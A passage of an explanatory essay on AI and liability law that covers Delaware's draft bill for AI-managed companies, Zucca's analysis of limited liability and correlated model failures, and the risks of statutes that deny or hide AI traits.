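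Abbott treats neutrality as a default that legislators can depart from for good reason, so he could accept a special rule for the calls. But if AI systems keep becoming less like people, the exceptions might outnumber the cases the default covers. Participants at the 2025 workshop also doubted that human care is a high enough standard. Under one proposal they discussed, an AI's behaviour would be unreasonable if it caused injuries more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same thing. This would help with vans but not with phone calls, because the calls don't cause injuries.

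### A company run by an AI agent

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million businesses, may soon test some of these choices. In July 2025, Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution ordering a framework for testing AI agents (Office of the Governor of Delaware, *Legislative Advisory #20*, 2025). The resulting draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dates from June 2026, but nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). The chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee has asked Meyer for documents about it (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

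The draft would create a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company or AIC. Each would have one owner, either a human or a Delaware business, and an AI agent as its manager. A committee of officials and appointees would approve each test, which could last up to two years.

The drafters made the word "person" cover an AI agent only "when used with respect to the manager". They may have needed this clause because, as *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains, American law lets legal persons manage some kinds of firm but reserves the management of corporations for human beings. The company, not the software, can sue and be sued. Under the draft, the owner keeps the profits, can dissolve the company, and must be able to shut the agent down. Stan (2026) writes in *Delaware AIC* that the plan would give an AI agent "its own legal entity", which could wrongly suggest that the agent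 owns the company.

The manager would also be "an agent of the AIC", a role that, on DeMott's account, software can't hold because it isn't a person. The draft gives the owner duties of loyalty and care towards the company but specifies none for the software. A reader who knows what human agents owe might therefore wrongly assume that the software owes the same, unless courts fill the gap from ordinary agency law.

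Courts would presume that the AI intended its actions and their foreseeable consequences, and that both it and the company knew any fact the AI could derive from its training. Suppose an AIC sells a used car that the manufacturer has recalled, and its model could have worked this out from the serial number. The company could not easily claim it didn't know. The presumption is a sensible way to protect the buyer, but it isn't evidence that the model considered the recall.

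The owner would not have to pay the company's debts. This protection would cover the AI's mistakes as long as the company is "adequately capitalized", which includes holding at least a minimum amount of cash set by the Secretary of State. An owner who used the company for fraud would lose the protection. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to take part is the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. Before dealing with the company, customers would have to be told about the shield and that Delaware does not endorse the product.

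### Many small companies, one model

In a November 2026 paper, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Whatever else personhood means, it separates the entity's money from its owner's and caps what the owner can lose. The paper suggests that this could leave victims with very little, and Zucca asks whether the people who could prevent harm would still have enough reason to do so.

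AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. Suppose an owner runs 100 AI agents and sets aside $10 million to cover the harm they do.

| | One company with $10 million | 100 companies with $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One agent causes $1 million of harm | The victim receives $1 million | The victim receives $100,000 |
| A fault in their shared model makes every agent cause $1 million of harm | Victims receive $10 million of $100 million | Victims receive $10 million of $100 million |

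The first row shows how owners can weaken a capital requirement for each company by splitting their businesses. The second shows why combining the companies isn't enough. Pooling money works when accidents happen independently, but agents that run on the same model can all fail at once. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but Zucca argues that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm.

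Zucca adds that capital rules can leave out rare disasters. Insurance regulators use a 99.5% standard, which roughly means insurers must hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. If a shared failure would happen once in 1,000 years, making it even rarer might not reduce the required capital, so the rule creates almost no incentive to prevent it.

He would add up liability across entities under common control, make developers liable for harm from defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to pay for it. Delaware's draft has none of these rules. It does stop one AIC from owning another and requires a separate application for each product, so splitting a business would be slow during the test. But Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that if the test goes well, she wants to move the company form from the test scheme into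 ordinary law, where committee approval might no longer slow such splitting.

### Ruling out too much

Careful drafting can also go wrong by denying traits that a system has. Abbott states flatly that AI "lacks humanlike consciousness and interests". His accident rule doesn't need this claim, because a manufacturer could pay for a van's careless driving whether or not the van had interests. Copying his sentence into a statute would create the same problem as the bills declaring AI nonsentient.

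O'Keefe and colleagues more cautiously leave open whether an AI system might have interests the law should protect. They acknowledge that the historical precedent for beings with legal duties and no rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. If an AI system with only duties turned out to be able to suffer, its status would be unjust even though the statute had never denied its sentience. So a law that imposes duties alone should probably include a date for reviewing the evidence on sentience.

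Neutral wording can hide abilities too. A hospital that buys "decision-support equipment" may not ask whether the equipment can order drugs by itself. The people who watched a video presenting chatbots as tools trusted the chatbots' answers more than those who watched one presenting them as companions. A drafter can avoid both errors by requiring tests and publication of the results, as version B does for falls.

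The sentence about sentience is harder to get right. "Implies nothing about whether any system is sentient" avoids taking a side, which "is not sentient" would do. But even the neutral wording might make some readers suspect that a system is sentient, because it raises the possibility.

The experiments on role words discussed earlier did not test disclaimers. Tesla's warnings to pay attention offer indirect evidence. Many Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving despite the warnings, though more might have been without them. In mock trials, jurors are often still influenced by evidence that a judge has told them to ignore, though explaining why they should ignore it seems to help.

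Researchers could test the care-home rule by showing one group version A, a second group version B, and a third group version B without its last sentence, then asking all three about each conclusion in the first table. They should ask again a week later, because people may remember the word "attendant" after forgetting the limits on it.
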